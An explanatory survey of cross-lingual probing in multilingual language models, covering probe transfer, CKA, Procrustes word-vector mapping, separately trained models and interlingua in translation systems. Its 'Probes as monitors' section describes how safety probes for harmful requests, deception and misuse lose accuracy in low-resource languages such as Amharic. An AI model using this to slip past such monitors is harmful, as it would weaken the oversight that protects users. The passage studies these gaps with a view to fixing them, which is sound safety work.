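# Cross-lingual probing and shared representations in multilingual language models

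## What does it mean for two languages to share a representation?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that handles text in many languages with a single set of learned weights. In cross-lingual probing, researchers record the numbers that the network computes for a piece of text and train a small classifier to recover some property from them, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a request is harmful. They then test the classifier on a language that was not in its training data. If it still works, they tend to conclude that the two languages "share a representation". That phrase covers at least four different claims, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

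### From text to vectors

Before the network processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. The same text can take far more tokens in one language than in another. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured this for one set of translated prompts, using the tokenizer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each word of the English version, they counted 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu.

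Each token then gets a vector, which in this model is a list of 3,584 numbers, and the vector passes through 28 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector on its own. So "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence but ends up with different ones beside "river" and beside "loan". The vector at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. To represent a whole sentence, researchers average the token vectors or use the vector of one token.

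Most of the early work used mBERT (Multilingual BERT), an encoder that Google released in November 2018. Google trained it to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, using Wikipedia text in 104 languages, without giving it translations. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022) documents that mBERT can still be fine-tuned on a task in one language and then do that task surprisingly well in another.

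Most of today's chat models are decoders, which predict the next token, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the text before it. Only the last token of the prompt can draw on the entire input, so Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) record that token's vector, at every depth, in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) argue in their survey, *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, that because a decoder has to produce words in a particular language, it must balance language-neutral and language-specific information rather than discard the latter.

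Comparing languages requires parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Some researchers train on these pairs to make a model's representations of two languages more similar. Others use them only for measurement. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, records which neurons respond to the same text in several languages, without changing the model's weights. When the content is matched, a difference between the English and Swahili activations can't come from the texts being about different things, though it could come from bad translation. Paganelli and colleagues translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine languages. They kept all ten versions of each problem together in either the training or the test data, so that a probe was never tested on a problem it had been trained on in another language.

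### Probes, patches and similarity scores

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the method formally. Let f be the model and f_l(x) its representation of input x at layer l. A probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z, for instance a part of speech. Researchers train g on labelled examples and keep f frozen. Usually g is linear: it multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In zero-shot probe transfer they train g on one language and test it, unchanged, on another. (In much of the literature "zero-shot transfer" means fine-tuning the whole model on one language, which is a different experiment, since the representations themselves then move.)

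The weights of a linear probe define one direction in the space of activations, and several directions span a subspace. Two languages share a subspace for a property if the model encodes that property along the same set of directions in both.

How much transfer to expect between two languages may depend on how different they are. Typological distance measures this difference, usually by comparing the grammatical features recorded for each language in the URIEL database. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that probes for verb agreement transferred less well as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs of languages. However, the probes for four of the seventeen languages scored at or below chance on their own language's data, so they had nothing to transfer.

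Probes only read activations, so finding out what the model does with an activation requires changing it. The standard method is activation patching, which copies some activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks the output. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used prompts about the capitals of countries. Within one model and one language, patching in activations from a prompt about a different country pushed the answer towards that country's capital in 76 to 98% of cases, depending on the language. Ablation is a blunter method that deletes a direction or a subspace and measures what the model then does worse.

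Many of these experiments draw on the idea of an interlingua, translation researchers' term for a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language used to express it.

Another family of methods skips individual properties and scores how similarly two languages arrange the same items overall. Let X hold the representations of n English sentences, one per row, and let Y hold those of their French translations in the same order, after subtracting from each column its mean. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, is

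$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0, when no coordinate in one language correlates with any coordinate in the other, to 1, when the two arrangements match up to rotation, reflection and overall scale. Its relatives SVCCA and PWCCA look for pairs of directions along which the two sets of activations correlate most, SVCCA after discarding directions with little variance, PWCCA by giving more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

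### Four claims and two animals

In a hypothetical model whose vectors have three coordinates, English *dog* lies at (1, 0, 0) and *cat* at (0, 1, 0). The third coordinate marks the language, 0 for English and 1 for French. French *chien* lies at (1, 0, 1) and *chat* at (0, 1, 1). A probe trained on the English words subtracts the second coordinate from the first and outputs "dog" if the result is positive. It gives *chien* a score of 1 and *chat* a score of −1, so it transfers perfectly to the French words.

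If the French words trade places, so that *chien* lies at (0, 1, 1) and *chat* at (1, 0, 1), they still differ only along the first two axes. The subspace is therefore the same as before, but the English probe gets every French word wrong.

CKA does not detect the swap. After subtracting the means, the English rows are (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0), and the French rows are the same with the signs reversed. Squaring the entries removes the signs, so the numerator and both norms in the denominator equal 1, and CKA is 1. Two items are too few for a fair test, since any two distinct points score 1 against any other two, but adding words would not change the result. If *wolf* is at (0.9, 0.3, 0) in English and French exchanges the first two coordinates of every word, CKA is still 1, because exchanging axes is a reflection and CKA is invariant to reflections. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this invariance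 because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, where nothing ties an axis in one network to the same axis in the other. Inside a single model, it matters a great deal which axis is which when one probe has to serve both languages.

Sharing a *subspace* is therefore a different claim from having *aligned points*. Hämmerl and colleagues call alignment weak if a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation, and strong if the translation is also nearer than any other word in the original word's language. The unswapped example is strongly aligned by straight-line distance, because *dog* is 1 away from *chien* and about 1.41 from *cat*. If French is moved out to 2 on the language axis, *chien* is 2 away from *dog* and the alignment is only weak, but the probe works exactly as before. This is roughly why Hämmerl and colleagues think similarity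 between full vectors is too crude a standard. A classifier can succeed if some projection of the space reduces the language component and keeps the information the task needs.

*Probe transfer* is a claim about one property at a time. Suppose we add *stone* at (0, 0, 0) and *pierre* at (0, 0, 1), keep the French animals swapped, and train a probe for "is an animal" on the English words. The probe adds the first two coordinates and predicts "animal" if the sum exceeds one half. It classifies all the French words correctly, even though the dog/cat probe gets every French animal wrong in the same model.

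Transfer can also fail partially. All the English examples have 0 on the third axis, so they cannot determine what weight a probe should put there. (A penalty on large weights would choose zero here, but real activations are less tidy.) Suppose the dog/cat probe has a weight of −2 on the language axis. Its English scores do not change, but in the unswapped model *chien* gets −1 and *chat* −3, so the probe classifies both as cats. It still ranks *chien* above *chat*, and moving the threshold to −2 would classify both French words correctly.

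These coordinates don't establish whether the model has a *shared mechanism*, a component or subspace that affects the model's behaviour in the same way in both languages when someone changes it. The later layers might not use the first two axes at all. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. The probe and the model are trained separately, so a good probe score shows that the representations correlate with the property, but not that the model uses it. He describes experiments in which a probe recovered a property from a model even though the model's training data had made that property useless for its task.

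### The swapped pair in a trained model

Something very like this swap also occurs in models that nobody built to show it. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 (sums wrap around, as hours do on a clock) in two invented languages that share no tokens. Addition alone does not fix which number in one language corresponds to which in the other, because multiplying every number by 5, modulo 113, keeps every correct sum correct. Other models learned subtraction as well, or learned to pick the larger of two numbers. The table gives averages over 20 models for each kind of training. Chance for the two probes is 0.5.

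| Measure | Addition only | Addition and subtraction | Addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two languages' answer subspaces (1 = identical) | 0.944 | 0.855 | 0.924 |
| Cosine similarity of corresponding answers | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.843 |
| Accuracy lost after removing the other language's subspace | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.979 |
| Accuracy of a transferred probe for "the answer is 0" | 0.502 | 0.857 | 0.759 |
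| Accuracy of a transferred probe for "the answer is 1" | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.735 |

With addition only, the two languages share a subspace almost completely (random subspaces of the same size overlap by 0.211), and both depend on it. Deleting the directions estimated from one language destroys accuracy in the other, whereas deleting a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowers accuracy by only 0.001. However, the representations of corresponding numbers point in unrelated directions, and a probe transfers between the languages no better than chance.

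When the task is subtraction, zero is the number that aligns across the two languages, because it has a distinctive role: a − a = 0 for every a. Its cosine similarity across the languages is 0.792, compared with an average of 0.032 for the other numbers. Accordingly, the probe for zero transfers between languages, while the probe for the number one does not. When the task is picking the larger number, which requires the numbers to have a fixed order, alignment is broad. Even then, decoding an answer computed in one language with the other language's output tokens gave the right number only 12.5% of the time, so similar directions do not guarantee that one language's readout works for the other.

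It is debatable how much "mechanism" the ablation establishes. It shows that both languages need the same directions, but not that a given activation has the same effect in each. With addition only, the effect evidently differs, since the cross-language readout was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. These are also toy models, without the shared names, borrowed words and mixed-language text that could anchor real languages to each other. They are still enough to show that a shared subspace, even one that both languages demonstrably use, does not guarantee aligned points or probe transfer.

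Shared representations also do not guarantee transfer between languages. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on move sequences from the board game Othello, written in several artificial languages. Some of the models learned a space that a probe-based measure counted as language-neutral, but fine-tuning in one language still did not carry over to the others.

### Probes as monitors

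Confusing these claims leads a linguist to a wrong theory of the model, and it can lead to missed alarms for anyone who relies on a probe in operation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists probes that detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and monitor for misuse in deployed products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are cheap to run because the model computes the activations anyway, and the best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes break when the kind of input changes. For example, those trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

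A change of language is another such shift, and it often produces the halfway failure from the example above, where the probe still ranks examples well but its threshold no longer works. Paganelli and colleagues built probes that predict, before a model begins to answer, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. A probe on Qwen3-4B, trained on English and tested on nine other languages, ranked a random success above a random failure 72.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for probes trained in each language. (This figure is the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%.) But the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed success rates was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the probes trained in each language. Such errors matter when probes are used to choose which model should answer a question. When English-trained probes chose among eight model configurations, 80.8%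 of the answers were right, compared with 85.9% when the strongest configuration answered every question, though using the probes cost a third less. Probes trained on the same number of examples, spread over ten languages, reached 86.6% and saved 13%.

Hallucination detectors, which try to catch invented facts, have the same trouble. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which true and false answers in Urdu are well separated, but the threshold learned from English would misclassify almost all of them. *CrossHallu* (2026) found losses between English and Arabic in all six models tested.

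Researchers disagree about whether the problem is ever worse than a misplaced threshold. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, start from the fact that models refuse only 43.9% of harmful requests in languages with little training text, compared with 87.9% in well-resourced languages. They extracted a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and found that it still separated harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85; the scores had only shifted downward. One or two examples per class in the target language were often enough to correct much of the threshold error, and adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the missing refusals.

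Balani and Panda think this test was too easy because the harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe could tell them apart by surface form. On data of that kind, their own English-trained probe scored at least 0.977 in all nine target languages. They then switched to XSTest, where harmless requests use the wording of dangerous ones (requests like "how do I kill a Python process"). French stayed at 0.993, but Swahili fell to 0.786, Telugu to 0.791 and Amharic to 0.561, which is close to guessing. Changing the threshold would not fix the Amharic result, because the probe barely ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Poor translation probably explains part of the Amharic result but not the Telugu one, since the Vietnamese translations had about the same measured quality as the Telugu ones and the Vietnamese score fell by only 0.019. However, as Balani and Panda describe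 their data, the harmful prompts also change between the two conditions, so the harder harmless prompts may not be the only cause of the drop.

If Aziz and colleagues are right, the owner of an English-trained monitor needs a handful of labelled examples per language. Balani and Panda's reading, however, implies that the monitor may pass its multilingual tests and still fail to distinguish a dangerous request in Amharic from an innocent one that sounds like it. They did not intervene on the activations, but they propose adding the English harmfulness direction to prompts in the weak languages and checking whether this restores the separation on the hard examples.

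## Can separately trained models of two languages be mapped onto each other?

A model that learns English and French together might represent them similarly only because both languages pass through the same weights. Researchers can rule that explanation out by training a separate model on each language and looking for a function that maps one model's vectors onto the other's. They started doing this in 2013, with models much simpler than mBERT.

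### Fitting a map from a dictionary

Static word-vector models give each word a single vector, which stays the same in every sentence. Training adjusts the vectors until they can be used to predict which words occur nearby, so words with similar contexts end up close together. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) plotted the English and Spanish vectors for the numbers one to five, rotated the plots by hand and saw that the two sets of points formed similar shapes. If the same were true of the rest of the vocabulary, a single linear map could translate all of it.

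To fit a linear map between the word vectors of two languages, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language and got their translations from Google Translate. They chose the matrix W that minimizes the sum of the squared distances ‖Wx_i − z_i‖², where x_i is the vector of the i-th word and z_i is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and took the target-language word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Researchers call this task bilingual dictionary induction.

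On the next 1,000 words by frequency, the first guess was right 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Picking the word with the most similar spelling was right 13% and 5% of the time. Using vectors trained on several billion words raised English-to-Spanish accuracy to 53%, even though the scoring counted synonyms as errors.

Testing on words outside the dictionary matters because, in a 300-dimensional space, an unrestricted linear map can usually send any 300 words exactly onto any other 300, even if the dictionary pairs words at random. The map can get other words right only if the two languages arrange their words in similar ways.

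### Procrustes mapping

Xing and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the mapping matrix W should only rotate or reflect the space, without stretching it. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) argued for this constraint in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*. If W maps English to Italian, similarity scores agree in both directions only if the transpose of W maps Italian back to English. A word mapped to Italian and back should return to where it started, so WᵀW must be the identity matrix. Such matrices are called orthogonal, and they preserve all lengths and angles.

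Let X and Y hold the dictionary's source and target vectors, one word per row and in the same order. The best orthogonal map, or Procrustes mapping, is

$$W^{\star}=\underset{W^{\top}W=I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where } X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection U, a stretch Σ along the axes and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. Because W preserves lengths, the only part of the squared distance that depends on W is −2 times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀXᵀY, so the best W maximizes this trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into a sum of the stretch factors, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀWᵀU. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and its diagonal entries all equal 1 when W = UVᵀ, which is the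 decomposition with the stretch removed.

Suppose *dog* is at (1, 0) and *cat* at (0, 1), while Spanish *perro* is at (0, 2) and *gato* at (−1, 0). Then

$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and W is the last matrix, a quarter turn. It sends *dog* to (0, 1), which has the same direction as *perro* but half its length. An unrestricted map would hit both Spanish words exactly, and it would do worse on other words. *Wolf*, at (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with *dog*. After the quarter turn it has the same similarity with *perro*, but after the unrestricted map the similarity is about 0.94, because the map has stretched one axis and squeezed the angle.

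The rotation can include a reflection, so it would also correct the swapped French animals in the previous section, where two axes were exchanged. A successful mapping is therefore evidence that two languages arrange their words alike, but not that their points were aligned before the mapping. There is no reason to expect that alignment from separately trained models.

In a test of translating English words into Italian, the orthogonal restriction raised accuracy only from 34% to 37%, and better ways of choosing among the candidate translations raised it to 43%. The difference was much larger with a bad dictionary. When Smith and colleagues used a dictionary containing only words spelled identically in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA", the unrestricted method's accuracy fell to 1%, while their method still reached 40%.

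### Finding the map without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, learned the mapping W without a bilingual dictionary. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while adjusting W to make the discriminator fail. This gave a rough map. They then took pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbour under that map, and used them as a dictionary to compute the Procrustes solution.

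A few vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many words, which makes nearest-neighbour search less reliable. The method corrects for this by doubling the cosine similarity of a candidate pair and then subtracting each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

From English to Spanish, accuracy was 81.7% without a dictionary and 81.4% with a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. Accuracy was lower for more distant languages, and going without a dictionary reduced it further, from 51.7% to 44.0% for Russian and from 42.7% to 32.5% for Chinese.

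This can work only because a language's cloud of word vectors is asymmetric. If the cloud looked the same from several sides, several rotations would fool the discriminator equally well, and training could not single out the one that matches words with their translations. The same problem arose with the models that learned only modular addition.

### The isomorphism assumption

All these methods assume that the two spaces are approximately isomorphic. For an orthogonal map, this means that the similarity of any two words equals the similarity of their translations:

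$$x_i\cdot x_j = y_i\cdot y_j\quad\text{for all } i, j$$

where y_i is the translation of x_i. If this holds exactly, and both spaces have the same number of dimensions, some orthogonal W carries every x_i onto its y_i.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested a weaker condition, whether graphs linking each language's words to their nearest neighbours are isomorphic. Two graphs are isomorphic if their words can be matched one-to-one in a way that preserves every link. The graphs were not isomorphic even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns paired with their Spanish translations, one produced isomorphic graphs.

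Two graphs fail that test if even a single link differs, so the researchers also measured how different the graphs were by comparing the eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its links. Isomorphic graphs have the same eigenvalues, so a difference of 0 is the best score. The table shows this measure alongside the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' method and that of a Procrustes map fitted on identically spelled words.

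| From English to | No dictionary (%) | Identically spelled words (%) | Graph difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The middle column suggests that the zeros fall short of refuting the assumption. A usable rotation from English to Finnish exists, but the dictionary-free search failed to find it. The search was also unstable. In about one run in ten, it did about as well on Greek, Estonian and Finnish as on Turkish. Finnish still scored zero with a larger corpus of 1.7 billion words.

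The choice of text and training method mattered as much as the language. English and Spanish vectors mapped well when both were trained on Wikipedia, both on parliamentary proceedings, or both on medical documents. When the two languages' texts came from different domains, accuracy without a dictionary was close to zero. It was also zero when Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm from the English ones, although those vectors did about as well as the original Spanish vectors on a Spanish word-similarity test.

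In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018), Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre dropped the discriminator. As *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) explains, their method makes a rough first map by comparing how similarities are distributed within each language, then improves it over repeated rounds. It succeeded in every scenario they tried. But in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020), Li, Luo and colleagues found that methods of this type still scored 0% on many distant pairs, such as English and Japanese, because the first map was too poor for the later rounds to improve.

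Even the best single linear map is only an approximation. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary and found that the further apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their maps differed.

### Distant languages or too little text?

Languages far from English also tend to have small Wikipedias, so their vectors might map poorly because they were trained on too little text. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tested this in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* by mapping English onto English, which rules out typological differences as a cause of failure. Vectors trained on a sample of the English Wikipedia matched vectors trained on all of it perfectly only once the sample reached a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rarer ones. Many languages have less text than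 that on Wikipedia.

They then put Spanish at a disadvantage. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct translation always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. All maps start from English and use a dictionary.

| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap | Spanish | Quechua | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.506 |
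| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 | 0.037 | 0.054 | −0.017 |
| Equal size, matched topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| Same, with inflections removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

(The two Spanish columns differ in the first row because the Quechua comparison used a smaller and poorer dictionary.)

Vulić and colleagues conclude that the differences between language pairs come mostly from the amount of text and the training. The Quechua columns partly support this, since Spanish is as hard to map as Quechua with about 400,000 words of text. But mapping almost always fails for both languages at that size, so the comparison can't show how much Quechua's grammar would matter with more text.

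Basque is the better test, and it fits the conclusion less well. Equalising size and topic removed only 0.048 of the 0.291 gap. Removing inflections took away another 0.114, but only because Spanish got much worse while Basque got slightly worse. Inflection is also itself one of the ways the languages differ. For Galician, a close relative of Spanish, equal samples reduced a small gap from 0.068 to 0.017. Too little text is clearly enough to break a mapping, but these results don't show that plenty of text would make every pair of languages map equally well.

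### Language models trained apart

It was unclear whether the results with static vectors, which ignore surrounding words, would carry over to modern models, whose vectors depend on context. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which builds on a 2020 experiment by Conneau, Wu and colleagues with separately trained BERT encoders, tested Goldfish, a set of decoders each trained on text in one language. The models in the main comparisons have 125 million parameters. In a check for leakage, at most 0.1% of sampled lines in the eight non-English corpora were English.

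The comparison covered Goldfish models of nine languages (36 pairs), using translated sentences from the FLORES collection. Similarity at the last layer, measured by CKA, averaged 0.78, but fell to 0.17 when one language's sentences were shuffled so that they were paired with random sentences instead of their translations. (The values for individual pairs in the appendix average slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.24.) Five models of about a billion parameters, each from a different research group, had a CKA of 0.71, or 0.18 with shuffling, so Goldfish's common design can't be the whole explanation. Similarity was much lower for single words in context, with a CKA of 0.38, or 0.03 with shuffling.

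As with static vectors, the results depended on both the amount of training text and the distance between the languages. CKA rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on the two smallest amounts were also smaller, with 39 million parameters. CKA fell as syntactic distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.64 over the 36 language pairs.

CKA can show that a good map may exist but does not supply one, so the researchers fitted Procrustes rotations on about 4,000 sentence pairs. For held-out sentences, the nearest neighbour of a rotated last-layer vector was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks brought the vectors closer to their targets but found the correct translation less often (81.4% and 80.9%), probably for the same reason that stretching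 misplaced *wolf*.

Although retrieval was good, the rotation fit loosely. In the four language pairs analysed in detail, the error left after rotation was 79 to 93% as large as the target vectors. The models matched along the 50 directions that carry most of the target's variation, but most of the error lay outside those directions.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

The same study then used activation patching across models. The researchers ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the country's name. They ran the German model on the equivalent German prompt about a different country. They replaced the German model's activations at the country's name with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer upwards. They reused the rotations fitted on whole sentences and did no further fitting on capitals or single words.

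The capital of the English prompt's country became more probable in the German model in 85% of 870 combinations of countries, compared with 98% when patching within the German model. For five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rates were 66 to 85% across models and 76 to 98% within a model. Random vectors with the same statistics as the English activations gave a rate of about 50%, and unrotated English activations gave a lower one.

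A case counts as a success if the log-probability of the new capital rises at all, even if the old one remains the top answer, so the abstract overstates the result when it describes the German model's prediction as flipping. The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language to favour the method. With the start fixed at the second layer, the success rate for German was 79.7%, against 48.5% for random vectors. The rotation also beat random vectors on six other relations, such as landmarks and their cities. The confidence intervals overlapped only for musical works and their composers, which had only 56 cases.

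Unrestricted linear maps often raised the probability of *both* capitals, sometimes the old one more than the new one, so the researchers excluded those maps. The rotation's scores could reflect a weaker version of the same effect. One could check by patching in a rotated activation from a third country and seeing whether the original donor's capital still becomes more probable. Still, a rotation fitted on news and other ordinary sentences seems unlikely to do this well on several unrelated facts unless the two models encoded them in similar arrangements.

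### Two models of English that disagree

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested how similar those arrangements are in detail. They trained 40 matched decoders of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and compared how the models represented English concepts only.

In one study, researchers aligned each pair of models by fitting a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common words. They then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether *wedding dress* lies nearer to *white* or to *red*. They averaged the disagreement between the paired models and subtracted the disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed. The excess was 0.014 for token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and 0.386 for the contextual vectors that later layers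 compute. The excess was largest in the middle layers. Two models can therefore appear almost perfectly aligned at the input and still organise English differently in later layers.

The jump from 0.014 to 0.386 probably exaggerates this. The measure uses raw distances along each contrast, so it grows with the length of the vectors. The peak in the middle layers remained when Mukherjee and colleagues gave all vectors the same length, but their other measures show no comparable jump. For cosine similarities between concepts, the excess rose only from 0.014 to 0.042, and for the concepts' nearest neighbours it was smaller in the contextual vectors (0.015 against 0.029).

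The rotation also doesn't affect the result, because it turns a model's concepts and contrasts together and so leaves every position along a contrast unchanged. This would explain why the excess was exactly 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to the embeddings or to the contextual vectors. They present this agreement as a robustness check, but it follows from the definition. However, because rotation has no effect, the difference they measured is one of shape, which no rotation could remove.

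The second language's contribution to that difference is less clear. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on whether they were trained on the same documents, but the bilingual model had trained for twice as many steps. With equal training steps, the excess was 0.53 or 0.32, but the English-only model had been trained on twice as much English. Each bilingual condition also had only one random seed.

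These differences are compatible with the high retrieval scores between Goldfish models. Retrieval only requires the correct translation to be nearer than the other sentences in the pool, which can happen even if one model associates wedding dresses with red slightly more than the other does.

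## Did multilingual translation systems learn an interlingua?

The models in the previous section needed a fitted map before one could use another's vectors. A translation system that handles many languages in one network has no such map, so any connection between the languages has to form during training. Translation researchers had described one possible connection, an interlingua, long before neural networks.

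Many rule-based systems translated by transfer. They analysed the source sentence, applied rules written for that pair of languages, and generated a sentence from the result. With n languages there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so a system for 100 languages would need 9,900 sets of transfer rules. Instead of transfer rules, an interlingual system has two components for each language, one that converts sentences into an abstract representation of their meaning and another that converts the representation back into sentences. That makes 2n components, or 200 for 100 languages. Adding another language takes two more components instead of 200 more sets of rules.

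Defining the interlingua was the hard part, because it has to express every distinction that any of the languages requires. Japanese, for example, has different words for an older and a younger brother, so an interlingua that serves Japanese has to record the difference. In the 1980s, the Distributed Language Translation project in Utrecht used a modified Esperanto as its interlingua, but designers struggled to get beyond narrow subject areas.

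### One network and a language token

Most early neural translation systems used a separate network for each language pair, so the number of pairs became a problem again. By 2016 Google supported more than 100 languages, which in theory required about 10,000 networks. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) instead trained a single network on many pairs.

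The network has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Before each token, an attention mechanism computes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, called the context vector. Johnson and colleagues selected the output language by putting a token that names it in front of the source sentence. They did not mark the source language.

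This let them request translations between language pairs that were absent from the training data, which they called zero-shot translation. They trained a network on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish translations, in both directions, and had it translate Portuguese into Spanish. It scored 24.75 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Translating through English with two separate networks scored 30.91, and a network trained on Portuguese–Spanish translations scored 31.50. For Spanish and Japanese, which are less closely related, zero-shot translation scored 9.14 and translating through English scored 18.00. However, further training on about a tenth of the Portuguese–Spanish data raised the first network's score to 31.77.

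To find out how zero-shot translation worked, Johnson and colleagues took a network trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean. They collected 74 sentences in all three languages, translated each version into the other two, and recorded the 9,978 context vectors. They then projected these into three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The vectors formed clusters, each containing translations of the same sentence from all three source languages. Johnson and colleagues call this a hint of an interlingua in their abstract, but state in their conclusion that the models learn a form of one.

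The clusters support the abstract's claim better than the conclusion's. t-SNE does not reliably preserve larger distances. To form a cluster, a sentence about the stratosphere only had to lie closer to its translations than to 73 sentences with other meanings. This is roughly weak alignment, which can hold even when representations differ greatly between languages.

The same paper contains a counter-example, a network trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. Many of its Portuguese-to-Spanish translations formed a large separate cluster, and these tended to be worse. The further a translation's vectors lay from those of the same sentence in a trained direction, the lower its BLEU score, with a correlation of −0.42. Distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in quality. The network still scored 21.62 BLEU, so some zero-shot translation is possible even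 without clean clusters.

Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, compared context vectors without projecting them. The network was trained on TED talks in 59 languages, and Stap measured the cosine similarity between its vectors when it translated the same sentence into English from two languages. The similarity was 0.86 for French and Portuguese and 0.78 for Greek and French, but Tamil's vectors were not very similar to those of any language with plenty of data.

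Stap then combined these similarities into a score for how much each language could gain from the others. The score correlated at 0.77 with the actual gain from multilingual training. But it also includes how far a language's bilingual system lagged behind the others, and a weak system has more room to improve, so the score could predict gains even if all languages were equally similar.

### An encoder that depends on the target

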